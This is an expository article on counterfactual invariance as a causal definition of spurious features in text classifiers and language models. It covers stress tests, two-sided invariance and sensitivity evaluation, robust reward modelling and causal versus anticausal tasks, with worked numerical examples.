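# Counterfactual invariance as a definition of spurious features

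## The definition and the causal ideas it rests on

A predictive model is counterfactually invariant to a feature of its input if its prediction would have been the same had that feature taken another value and everything else stayed as it was. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proposed this property in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* as a formal account of "spurious correlation", a term that people in machine learning had mostly used intuitively. Informally, the term refers to a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that the person examining the model thinks should not matter. The standard examples involve text classifiers, which take a passage and output a label such as "positive review" or "negative review".

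### Stress tests

The idea starts from a test that changes one feature of an input and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. If a restaurant review contains the words "tasty Mexican food", changing "Mexican" to "Indian" should not change the predicted sentiment, because the cuisine has no bearing on whether the reviewer enjoyed the meal. Veitch and colleagues call checks of this kind stress tests. The feature being tested, here the cuisine, is the cue, written Z.

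ConceptNet's 2017 programming tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, works through an early example. It builds a sentiment classifier from a public list of positive and negative words and off-the-shelf word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings and are derived from large amounts of web text. The classifier correctly labeled 95% of held-out sentiment words. On a scale where higher means more positive, it also gave "Let's go get Italian food" a score of 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" 1.41, and with "Mexican" 0.39.

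*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the practice into a method. Its invariance test applies a change that preserves the true label and counts how often the prediction changes. In tests of three commercial services and two research models of the time, swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed between 6.4% and 20.8% of sentiment predictions, depending on the system.

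Much larger models still fail. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in the inputs to 16 language models and collected 1.9 billion data points. They wrote each sentence so that the label doesn't depend on the name. If a country's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", the right answer is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. The models' predictions still changed with the name, consistently favoring Western and wealthier countries. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) describes a stricter test, which changes only the text around the target sentence. When the task was to infer gender, minimal, uninformative context changed the outputs of every model tested.

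### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Veitch and colleagues use tools from causal inference to define exactly what a stress test tests. A causal graph represents each variable as a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A may influence B. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence. A dashed line joins two variables that are associated without either causing the other, perhaps because something else causes both (confounding) or because whether a case enters the dataset depends on both (selection).

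In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from hospital notes. The physician's diagnosis Y influences the note X, and so does the hospital Z, through its writing style and boilerplate. In the causal diagram, a dashed line joins Y and Z because some hospitals see more of the condition than others.

An intervention, written do(Z = z), sets Z to the value z regardless of what would normally determine it. Learning that a note comes from a hospital with many cases raises the probability of the diagnosis, but sending the same patient to that hospital to have the note written does not make the patient ill. So the distribution of Y given Z = z can differ from the distribution of Y under do(Z = z), and the difference is the part of the association that Z did not cause.

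Potential outcomes apply this to individual cases. X(z) is the text that would have existed had the cue been z. For a note from hospital A, X(A) is the actual text and X(B) is the counterfactual text. We can observe only one of the two for each patient, so claims about counterfactuals always depend on assumptions.

An intervention yields a distribution over a population, whereas a counterfactual concerns a single case. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) gives the usual formula for a counterfactual, Y_x(u) = f(x, u), in which the background circumstances u stay the same and only x changes. Suppose u is a fair coin, 0 or 1, and a model outputs 1 exactly when Z differs from u. The output is 1 half the time under both do(Z = 0) and do(Z = 1), so Z makes no difference to the distribution of outputs, but changing Z flips the output in every individual case.

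### The definition

Veitch and colleagues define a predictor f as counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere, for all values z and z′ of the cue.

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions that have probability zero. Otherwise, the condition must hold for each individual case and each pair of values, so the coin model above fails it completely. Later authors have proposed competing versions, some of them weaker.

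The formula does not include the true label Y, so a model can be invariant without being accurate. For example, a model that outputs "positive" for every review is invariant to cuisine but useless as a classifier. The practical aim is therefore to find the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones. Checking whether a model responds to edits that do change the true label (counterfactual sensitivity) requires a separate test.

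Veitch and colleagues also prove that if Z takes discrete values, there is a well-defined part of the text that Z does not influence, and a predictor is invariant exactly when it is a function of that part alone. This condition is quite demanding. Suppose the task is to predict how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and the cue is the reviewer's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. An invariant predictor cannot use their length or detail either, because sentiment influenced both.

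### The label, the prediction and the correlation

Three claims about a cue are often confused. The first is that changing the cue would not change the true label, which is a claim about the world. The second is counterfactual invariance, a claim about the model, which means that changing the cue would not change the model's prediction. The third is that the cue and the label are correlated, which is a claim about the dataset. None of these claims implies either of the others.

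In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" to distinguish words that affect the label from words that only correlate with it. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. Eisenstein also builds a toy grammar in which a parameter α sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise and sushi with complaint. The probability that a pizza sentence is positive is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.8, 90% of pizza sentences are positive, although the food never influences the sentiment.

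The grammar can also produce the reverse case. Suppose half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones use a negated verb ("wasn't"). "Delicious" then appears equally often in both, so it has no correlation with the label. But replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of any sentence it appears in.

Stress tests are appealing because they change a feature that is assumed not to affect the correct label, so the prediction should not change either. That assumption can be wrong. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that for many of the features researchers call spurious in language tasks, the label is not invariant to the feature. Forcing a model to be invariant to such a feature makes it ignore information the task needs.

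### Who chooses the cue

The formula does not specify which cue Z should represent. It can express a sensible requirement, such as that a sentiment classifier be invariant to cuisine, or an absurd one, such as that it be invariant to adjectives of praise. Veitch and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst because it depends on the problem. For example, using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be reasonable in one application but not in another. Eisenstein goes further and argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge.

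Causal facts alone do not settle the choice either. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses the correlation between tides and the brightness of the night. A statistician would call it spurious, since the phase of the moon explains the association and shifting the tide would not brighten the sky. But the correlation is also stable, so someone who can measure only the tide might well want to use it to predict brightness.

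Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this judgement explicitly in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Following a policy they developed with domain experts, they labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires, and they trained for consistency only where it does not. Gender can therefore be irrelevant in one prompt and relevant in another. The mathematics applies only after this labelling, and anyone who disagrees with the result can challenge the policy.

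### What has to stay fixed

"All else fixed" means that everything the cue does not influence stays the same, while whatever it does influence changes with it, which can include other words. It can be hard to decide what the cue influences. Feder and colleagues consider rewriting an American text as a British one. "Colors" should plainly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's location influences the subject matter or just the spelling. They also mention turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" constant. Even a fluent writer would struggle to say what the result should be.

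Sentiment raises the same problem and is also hard to measure. If enthusiasm makes reviews longer, a less enthusiastic reviewer would have written a shorter review, so reversing the adjectives in the original does not produce the counterfactual text. No dataset records sentiment directly, so Veitch and colleagues use star ratings as a proxy, separating reviews with one or two stars from those with four or five. But X(z) refers to a change in the sentiment, and changing the stars in a database would leave the text as it was. The proxy is also wrong when a reviewer praises the shoes but gives two stars for late delivery. For their stress tests, they swapped positive and negative adjectives, which they describe as producing a limited set of counterfactual pairs. A model could pass that test and still respond to length or tone.

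Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that every edit, even to one word, combines the intended change with a particular wording, so "the effect of gender on the output" has no single value unless all wordings of the change have the same effect. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. A changed answer after a gender swap still counts against strict invariance, but it is poor evidence that the model is responding to gender in particular, because paraphrasing changed answers almost as often.

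The older airline figures look weaker because Ribeiro and colleagues also swapped neutral words for other neutral words, which changed 9.4% to 16.2% of predictions. For three of the five systems, this changed more predictions than swapping the place names did. A consistent direction of change is better evidence than the number of changes. When Yang and colleagues changed professional biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5, an effect clearly distinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

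### A numerical example

A small dataset can show why an ordinary classifier comes to depend on a cue. Let Y be the sentiment of a restaurant review, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, each with probability 0.5. Let C be the content word, 1 for praise and 0 for complaint, and suppose it matches Y with probability 0.9. Let Z be the cuisine, 1 for Indian and 0 for Mexican, and suppose it matches Y with probability 0.95 because of how the data happened to be collected. C and Z are independent given Y. The text X is the pair (C, Z), so the counterfactual text X(z) is (C, z), which keeps the content word and sets the cuisine to z.

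The best predictor on this data adds up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Y = 1 divided by the probability of Y = 0. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the general form. When content and cue are independent given the label, the log-odds split into a term for the content plus a term for the cue, and the cue's term is

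λ(z) = ln [ P(Z = z | Y = 1) / P(Z = z | Y = 0) ].

Here the content contributes ±ln(0.9/0.1) = ±ln 9 = ±2.20, and the cue contributes ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±ln 19 = ±2.94. There is no other term because the two classes are equally common.

| Content C | Cue Z | Share of data | Log-odds of Y = 1 | Best prediction of P(Y = 1) | Prediction from C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| praise (1) | Indian (1) | 43% | +5.14 | 0.994 | 0.9 |
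| praise (1) | Mexican (0) | 7% | −0.75 | 0.321 | 0.9 |
| complaint (0) | Indian (1) | 7% | +0.75 | 0.679 | 0.1 |
| complaint (0) | Mexican (0) | 43% | −5.14 | 0.006 | 0.1 |

Whenever content and cue disagree, the prediction follows the cue, because 2.94 is greater than 2.20. The model therefore classifies a review praising a Mexican restaurant as negative. The stress test flips the predicted class for each of the four texts.

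The label is invariant to the cue, but only because the set-up stipulates that cuisine has no influence on sentiment. The table cannot show this, because its numbers would be exactly the same if cuisine did determine, 95% of the time, how much people enjoyed their meals.

An invariant predictor must give the same output for (C, 0) and (C, 1), so it can use only C. The best such predictor is shown in the last column of the table and is right 90% of the time. The predictor that follows the cue is right 95% of the time, so training that rewards only accuracy on this data will favour the cue.

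## Invariance and sensitivity together as a test of what a model relies on

Training that rewards only invariance also goes wrong, because a model can become invariant by giving every input the same answer. Veitch and colleagues saw this in an experiment on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. During training they penalised the model for depending on negation words such as "not". When they set the penalty too high, the model gave every pair of sentences the same label, and its accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst was zero.

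A model that gives the same answer to every input can pass an invariance test even if the test also requires correct answers. *FormInv* (2026) measures how much a model's answers vary across rewordings of the same mathematical theorem. A model that called every version false would show no variation, so *FormInv* relies mainly on a stricter score that counts a theorem only if the model is right about every version. But all the theorems in the benchmark are true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score.

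### Counterfactual sensitivity

These scores don't test edits that change the correct answer. A model is counterfactually sensitive if its prediction changes when an edit changes the true label. Let x be a text with label y, and x* an edited version with a different label y*. The weak form of the condition is f(x) ≠ f(x*). The strong form requires both predictions to be correct, so f(x) = y and f(x*) = y*.

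*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports the weak form as a flip rate and the strong form as a "correct flip rate", using pairs of a harmful example and a minimally edited benign one. The difference between the two rates is the share of pairs in which the model labels the harmful example benign and the benign one harmful.

The "true label" of an edited text here means the label a competent reader would give it, since changing "delicious" to "disgusting" in a review does not change how much the reviewer enjoyed the meal. Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the label, while adding one tests whether it is sufficient to produce the label. These are separate properties, each with its own probability (of necessity and of sufficiency).

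### The two-sided test

In the two-sided test, the prediction should stay the same when an edit changes the cue but not the label, and it should change when an edit changes the label but not the cue. This makes reliance testable by defining it as the extent to which changing a feature changes the model's prediction.

A model passes if its predictions change under content edits but not under cue edits, as we would expect if it uses the content and not this cue. If its predictions change under both, it may be using both, or it may be unstable and react to any rewording. If they change only under cue edits, the model relies on the cue instead of the content. If they change under neither, the model either gives the same output for every input or depends on something that neither edit changed. A sentiment classifier that counts exclamation marks would behave this way, and so would a language inference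 model that sees only the hypothesis, if all the edits were to the premise.

The restaurant reviews provide an example of each. For a review that praises an Indian restaurant (C = 1, Z = 1), the best predictor on the training data gives a 0.994 probability of positive sentiment. Changing the cuisine to Mexican lowers this by 0.67, to 0.321, while changing the praise to a complaint lowers it by 0.32, to 0.679. The cue moves the prediction about twice as far as the content does. The shifts are the same size for the other three texts, so these are also the average shifts.

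| Predictor | Accuracy on the training data | Cue edits: class changes | Cue edits: average shift | Content edits: class changes | Content edits: average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Content only | 90% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Cue only | 95% | 100% | 0.90 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 if praise and Indian, otherwise 0 | 92.5% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Best on the training data | 95% | 100% | 0.67 | 0% | 0.32 |

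Only the content-only predictor passes both sides, and accuracy on the training data ranks it below every other predictor except the constant one.

Passing the sensitivity test alone is no better a guarantee than passing the invariance test alone. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept out of a language model's internal activations. The probes were supposed to measure what a restaurant review says about the service, but Klein trained them on reviews in which opinions of service and food usually agreed. Among the probes with near-best accuracy, rewriting the service opinion always moved the score by at least 0.84 times the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. Rewriting only the food opinion moved it by 0.26 to 0.89 times that gap across probes. Some "service" scores were therefore largely food scores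 as well, which could not be detected from the probes' accuracy or their response to service edits.

### Flip rates and probability shifts

The conclusion from the last row of the table depends heavily on the choice of measure. By flip rate, the best predictor on the training data looks identical to the cue-only predictor, as if it ignored the content. The average shift shows that it does use the content. The effects of the two edits are even closer in log-odds, where the cue edit moves the prediction by 5.89 and the content edit by 4.39, a ratio of 1.3 rather than the 2.1 given by the average shift.

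Flip rates also depend on the decision threshold. If the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.7, only reviews that praise an Indian restaurant count as positive. The model's flip rates then become 50% for each kind of edit, as in the fourth row, although its probabilities have not changed. The flip rate is still the relevant measure for anyone who acts on the predicted class, because it counts changed decisions. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) therefore proposes measuring both how much a clinical model's predicted probability varies when demographic variables change and how often it crosses the decision threshold.

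Flip rates are also poor at detecting small effects. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures comparing a model's whole output distribution before and after each edit could detect moderate effects, while flip rate detected them barely more often than the 5% expected by chance.

Average shifts can also mislead, because shifts in opposite directions cancel if the average keeps their signs. Klein trained probes on reviews in which service and food opinions were uncorrelated. For the typical probe, food edits produced a signed average shift of 0.07 of the gap, but an average absolute shift of 0.25. Most of the systematic shift in one direction was gone, but the scores of individual reviews still changed.

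Like gender swaps, which were compared with paraphrases, label-changing edits need a baseline. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) estimates that about 5% of decisions flip when an edit changes only punctuation or swaps one word for a synonym, so a 5% flip rate after a label-changing edit is not evidence of sensitivity.

Because free-text answers have no class label that can change, Demir and colleagues grade the responses to both versions of a prompt with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. They grade both responses against the same version of the prompt, so that a difference in score reflects the responses and not the edit's effect on the reward model.

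### Excessive invariance in vision

Vision researchers were among the first to study models that are too invariant. Much of their earlier work concerned adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image alters the prediction but not the true label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that deep networks also fail to respond to a wide range of changes that are relevant to the task. They attributed this partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, and extended it to encourage models to use all the relevant features.

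*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that the usual defence, training classifiers to resist small changes, left them more vulnerable to label-changing edits than undefended classifiers were.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why. The defence picks a distance ε and trains the model to give the same prediction for every image within ε of the original. If ε is larger than the distance to the nearest image with a different label, the model has to get that image wrong. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

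Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep predicting the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered images within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm, but on those altered by hand it agreed on 12%, which is no better than chance.

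A distance measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would avoid the conflict, but they prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task.

The same thing can happen with text if some of the edits meant to preserve the label change it, and then no model can pass both sides of the test. If every edit in the set does preserve the label, the content-only predictor passes both sides completely.

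### Directional tests and contrast sets in language

Ribeiro and colleagues paired their invariance tests with directional expectation tests, which specify how an edit should affect the prediction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. In 2019, Google's commercial service failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases. Such a test is a lenient check on sensitivity because a model fails only if the score rises by more than 0.1, so a model that always makes the same prediction passes.

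Their tests of whether a model can identify duplicate questions come closer to a two-sided design. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not affect the answer, but the research model BERT changed its answer in 11.8% of cases. Replacing the name in only one question means the two are no longer duplicates, but BERT classified them as duplicates in 35.1% of cases. Too little sensitivity was therefore the larger problem on this pair of tests. However, the expected answer in the second test is always "not duplicates", so a model that always gave that answer would pass both.

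Gardner, Basmova and colleagues closed that loophole in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They had experts make small edits to test examples that usually changed the correct label but left any misleading patterns in the original wording in place. A set counts toward a model's "contrast consistency" only if the model answers the original and all its edited versions correctly. A constant predictor therefore fails every set in which the label changes, and so does a model that relies only on a misleading pattern, because the pattern is the same throughout the set.

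Across ten datasets, models of the time did worse on the edited examples than on the originals. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

Grammatical parsing produced one of the worst results. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" modifies "talks", but if it is changed to "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser was right about both versions in only 17.3% of sets. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it relied on the words before the phrase and almost never on the phrase itself.

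"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" says that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model is right, because nobody can label every input near the original. The two-sided test has the same limit, since a model that passes may still depend on a cue nobody thought to edit.

### Training a reward model on both kinds of pair

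The same pairing can serve as training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used it to train reward models, whose scores guide the training of language models. Reward models often learn to favour long or neatly formatted answers, because the answers people preferred in the training data tend to have those features.

The Crome method adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. For a causal pair, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one quality, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. For a neutral pair, two existing answers are placed under an unrelated question. Since neither answer is useful for that question, the reward model learns to score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. With neutral pairs, researchers don't have to list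 the spurious cues in advance.

Let Δ be the difference between the two scores and σ the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability. The loss for a causal pair is −ln σ(Δ), which falls as the better answer's score rises relative to the other's. The loss for a neutral pair is −½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)], which is lowest when Δ = 0.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome picked the better answer 87.8% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier robust training method. With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome led RRM by only about one point and did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

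Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change in another benchmark, reWordBench. Much of that advantage came from Crome's higher accuracy on the original benchmark, since its accuracy dropped by 19.8% on the altered version, not much less than RRM's 21.5%.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared versions of the training data. Every version that included neutral pairs did better than the one with only causal pairs, so causal pairs alone had not been enough to teach the model what to disregard. They did not test a version with only neutral pairs, so the comparison does not show how much the causal pairs contributed.

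### Language models tested on both sides

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) gave six leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered versions of 50 well-known programming problems. The researchers ran the models' code against the original problem's tests, so code that passed had solved the original problem. When they deleted 90% of a problem's wording, 85% of the programs still passed. When they changed a pivotal word, such as "max" to "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing. Even this figure probably overstates the models' sensitivity to the edit, because it includes programs that failed because of ordinary bugs.

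The function's name explained part of the result. Replacing a descriptive name with a neutral one lowered pass rates by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the kind of edit. The models had been using the name to recognise a familiar problem, which made them look robust when text was missing but also made them fail to respond to changes in meaning.

Other evaluations are designed to separate the two errors. *DeltaLogic* (2026) edits the premises of logic problems. It defines "inertia" as keeping the old answer when the correct one has changed, and "over-flip" as changing the answer when it should have stayed the same. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) makes some edits that don't affect a paper's soundness, such as switching to British spelling, and others that damage its reasoning. The AI reviewers did not catch the damage.

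One-sided evaluations still appear. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that irrelevant detail rarely changed the moral content that eight models identified in a situation. It also warns that high stability is hard to interpret without separately checking the quality of the answers.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for language models that grade other models' work. Some edits, such as reordering the grading criteria, should not change the grade. Others make the answer worse or add a requirement it doesn't meet, and these should lower the grade. The results below are for grading conversations (MT-Bench) and checking maths solutions (GSM8K), with edits generated by the model Kimi K3.

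| Judge | MT-Bench: grade changed when it should not | MT-Bench: degradation detected | GSM8K: grade changed when it should not | GSM8K: degradation detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 65.4% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2% | 68.9% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.4% | 53.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

On MT-Bench, the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, is the most stable but also the worst at noticing degraded answers. An invariance test alone would have ranked it first. The apparent trade-off between stability and sensitivity disappears on the maths problems, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the best on both measures and Gemma is the worst.

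The sensitivity scores are less certain than the invariance scores. When Hassell and colleagues used a different model to generate the edits, the share of wrongly changed grades moved by an average of 0.5 percentage points, but the detection rate moved by 7.5. Degradations can be obvious or subtle, so the detection rate partly measures how severe they were.

### Combining the two into one score

A training objective that combines sensitivity and invariance has to weight them against each other, and the weights determine how much of one is given up for the other when they conflict. Crome gives the two losses equal weight. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions from facial movements, weights them separately. Its sensitivity term requires the score for an emotion to change by at least a set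 margin when a relevant facial movement is removed, and its invariance term penalises any change in the score when an irrelevant one is removed.

An evaluation can report both the share of label-preserving edits under which the prediction stays the same and the share of label-changing edits under which it changes. Averaging the two allows a single ranking, which is often convenient, but it gives the constant predictor 0.5, the same score as the rule that requires both praise and an Indian restaurant.

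The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), is stricter because it is zero if either number is zero. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses it for a related task, changing single facts in a language model, where the targeted answer should change and answers about similar subjects should not. In the restaurant example, the two-condition rule scores 0.5, while the constant predictor and the cue-only predictor both score 0 even though their faults are quite different.

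The harmonic mean can also hide differences between usable models. On the MT-Bench results above, it gives GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same score, 77.2%, although DeepSeek wrongly changes its grade about twice as often.

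## Causal and anticausal text tasks

A two-sided test needs edited texts, which are hard to produce for a cue such as sentiment. Ordinary data can partly replace them, but the conclusions we can draw about invariance depend on how the text, the label and the cue were generated. Veitch and colleagues therefore distinguish causal-direction tasks, in which the text influences the label, from anticausal tasks, in which the label influences the text.

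### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The distinction goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). A model always predicts the label from the input, but in the process that produced the data, either one may cause the other. Handwriting recognition is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image from which the model must recover the 7.

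Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is unrelated to how common each cause is, so one can change without the other. In the restaurant data, the reviewer's opinion Y produces the content word C. If the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 80%, satisfied reviewers still write praise 90% of the time, but the probability that a review containing praise is positive rises from 0.90 to 0.97. So in an anticausal task, the best prediction from the text can change even when the way people write does not. In a causal-direction task, the model has to learn the mechanism itself, which should stay fixed when the mix of texts changes.

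The causal direction of a task should affect how much it benefits from semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the training data. Unlabelled texts show which texts are common. If the text causes the label, that should give no information about how the label depends on the text. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) compared published results in language processing. Unlabelled text improved scores by an average of 1.70 points in 50 anticausal cases and 0.04 points in 55 causal ones. The two groups contain different tasks, so direction may not explain the whole gap. But a controlled experiment on translation between English and a simple letter cipher showed the same pattern. Unlabelled text raised the translation score by 38 points in the anticausal direction and by 2 to 4 points in the causal one.

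Schölkopf and colleagues considered one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause. Veitch and colleagues added a cue that may be associated with the label.

### Two graphs and three parts of a text

One example of a task in the causal direction is predicting whether shoppers will vote a review helpful, with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue Z. Shoppers read the review before they vote, so the text X influences the label Y. The worry is that changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction.

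The anticausal example is predicting a film reviewer's star rating from the review. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the rating Y influences the text X. The cue is the film's genre, and a model might wrongly change its predicted rating if "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, were replaced with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor. In both the causal and anticausal graphs, an arrow runs from the cue to the text, and a dashed line joins the cue and the label.

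A complete causal account of a review would need variables for topic, tone, writing quality and much else. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by dividing the text only by how each part relates to the cue and the label. The first column below gives shorthand names for their three parts.

| Part of the text | Helpfulness votes, with sentiment as the cue | Star rating, with genre as the cue |
|---|---|---|
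| Cue-free: the cue does not influence it | The topic of the review, if sentiment does not affect it | "I loved every minute", if people write this about any genre |
| Label-free: it does not influence the label (causal direction), or the label does not influence it (anticausal) | "Great" rather than "bad", if voters don't care about tone | "Spaceship" or "wedding", if these appear in good and bad reviews alike |
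| Shared: it is tied to both | Length and detail, if enthusiastic reviewers write more and voters like it | "Adam Sandler", if he appears in good comedies and in bad films of other genres |

Every entry depends on the condition in its "if" clause, and a single word can belong to more than one part. The restaurant data are easy to divide because C is the cue-free part, the cuisine word is the label-free part, and there is no shared part.

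Real text rarely has such cleanly separated parts. Matton and colleagues predict occupation from biographies, with gender as the cue, and use an anticausal graph with no shared part. They assume that occupation affects a biography only through content that gender does not affect, such as job responsibilities. That is plausible for "teaches undergraduates", but the word "actress" depends on both occupation and gender.

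### How a label and a cue become associated

In the causal-direction graph, the cue can affect the label through the shared part of the text. If enthusiasm makes reviews longer and length makes them more helpful, then sentiment influences the helpfulness votes. An analyst may still want a predictor that doesn't depend on sentiment, but the association would remain in a perfectly run experiment that varied sentiment.

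In confounding, by contrast, a third variable influences both the cue and the label. Veitch and colleagues suggest that books may attract more positive reviews than other products, and that book buyers may be more willing to mark reviews as helpful. Sentiment and helpfulness would then rise together even if no voter cared about sentiment. An anticausal example is an audience effect in which fans of romantic comedies rate all films higher than horror fans do.

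Selection produces an association between label and cue when both affect whether a case is included in the data. Suppose a dataset contains only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the dataset will have unusually high ratings. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) gives a medical example in which people with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, as are people of higher socioeconomic status. Disease and status can then be associated among the people tested even if they are unrelated in the population.

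Either route could have produced the 95% match between cuisine and sentiment in the restaurant data:

- **Confounding.** Half the reviews come from a city with mostly Indian restaurants and satisfied diners, and half from a city with mostly Mexican restaurants and dissatisfied diners. If cuisine and sentiment each follow their city's pattern 97.4% of the time, independently, they match each other in 95% of reviews.
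- **Selection.** Cuisine and sentiment are unrelated among all reviews, but whoever collected the data kept every positive Indian and negative Mexican review and only one in 19 of the rest.

Both stories give the same table of frequencies, so only knowledge of how the collection worked can tell them apart.

Conditioning on a common effect can link cue and label even when they show no association in the full dataset. Suppose sentiment and cuisine are unrelated and evenly split, and the word "vindaloo" appears exactly when the restaurant is Indian and the reviewer liked the meal. Among reviews without the word, all those of Indian restaurants are negative, while those of Mexican restaurants are half positive and half negative. Cuisine therefore gives a model a lot of information about sentiment when the word is absent. This happens in the anticausal graph whenever the text has a shared part,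 since label and cue both influence that part and the model must use it as input. Selection has the same structure, except that the common effect is inclusion in the dataset and the conditioning happens before training.

Other work adds routes that the dashed line does not cover. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, include features that the label itself generates (an arrow from Y to Z). They created one by inserting "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews according to whether the review was labelled helpful. Anthis and Veitch describe measurement error, in which the cue affects the recorded label but not the true one. In their example, race does not influence whether someone commits a crime but does influence whether police and prosecutors pursue it, so a dataset of prosecuted crimes links race to "crime".

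Classifiers trained in the ordinary way use these associations whatever their origin. Grunenwald and colleagues built versions of the book review data with a label-generated feature, with confounding and with selection. Standard classifiers were 81% to 87% accurate on data like their training data. When the researchers reversed the association, accuracy fell to 12% for the label-generated feature, 50% for confounding and 54% for selection. These differences are weak evidence of which mechanism is worst, because the strength and form of the cue also differed.

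### Purely spurious associations

Veitch and colleagues single out one case that matches a common intuition about spuriousness. An association between label and cue is purely spurious if, once we know the cue and the cue-free part of the text, the rest of the text says nothing more about the label. Writing X_Z^⊥ for the cue-free part, the condition is

Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z,

where the middle ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given".

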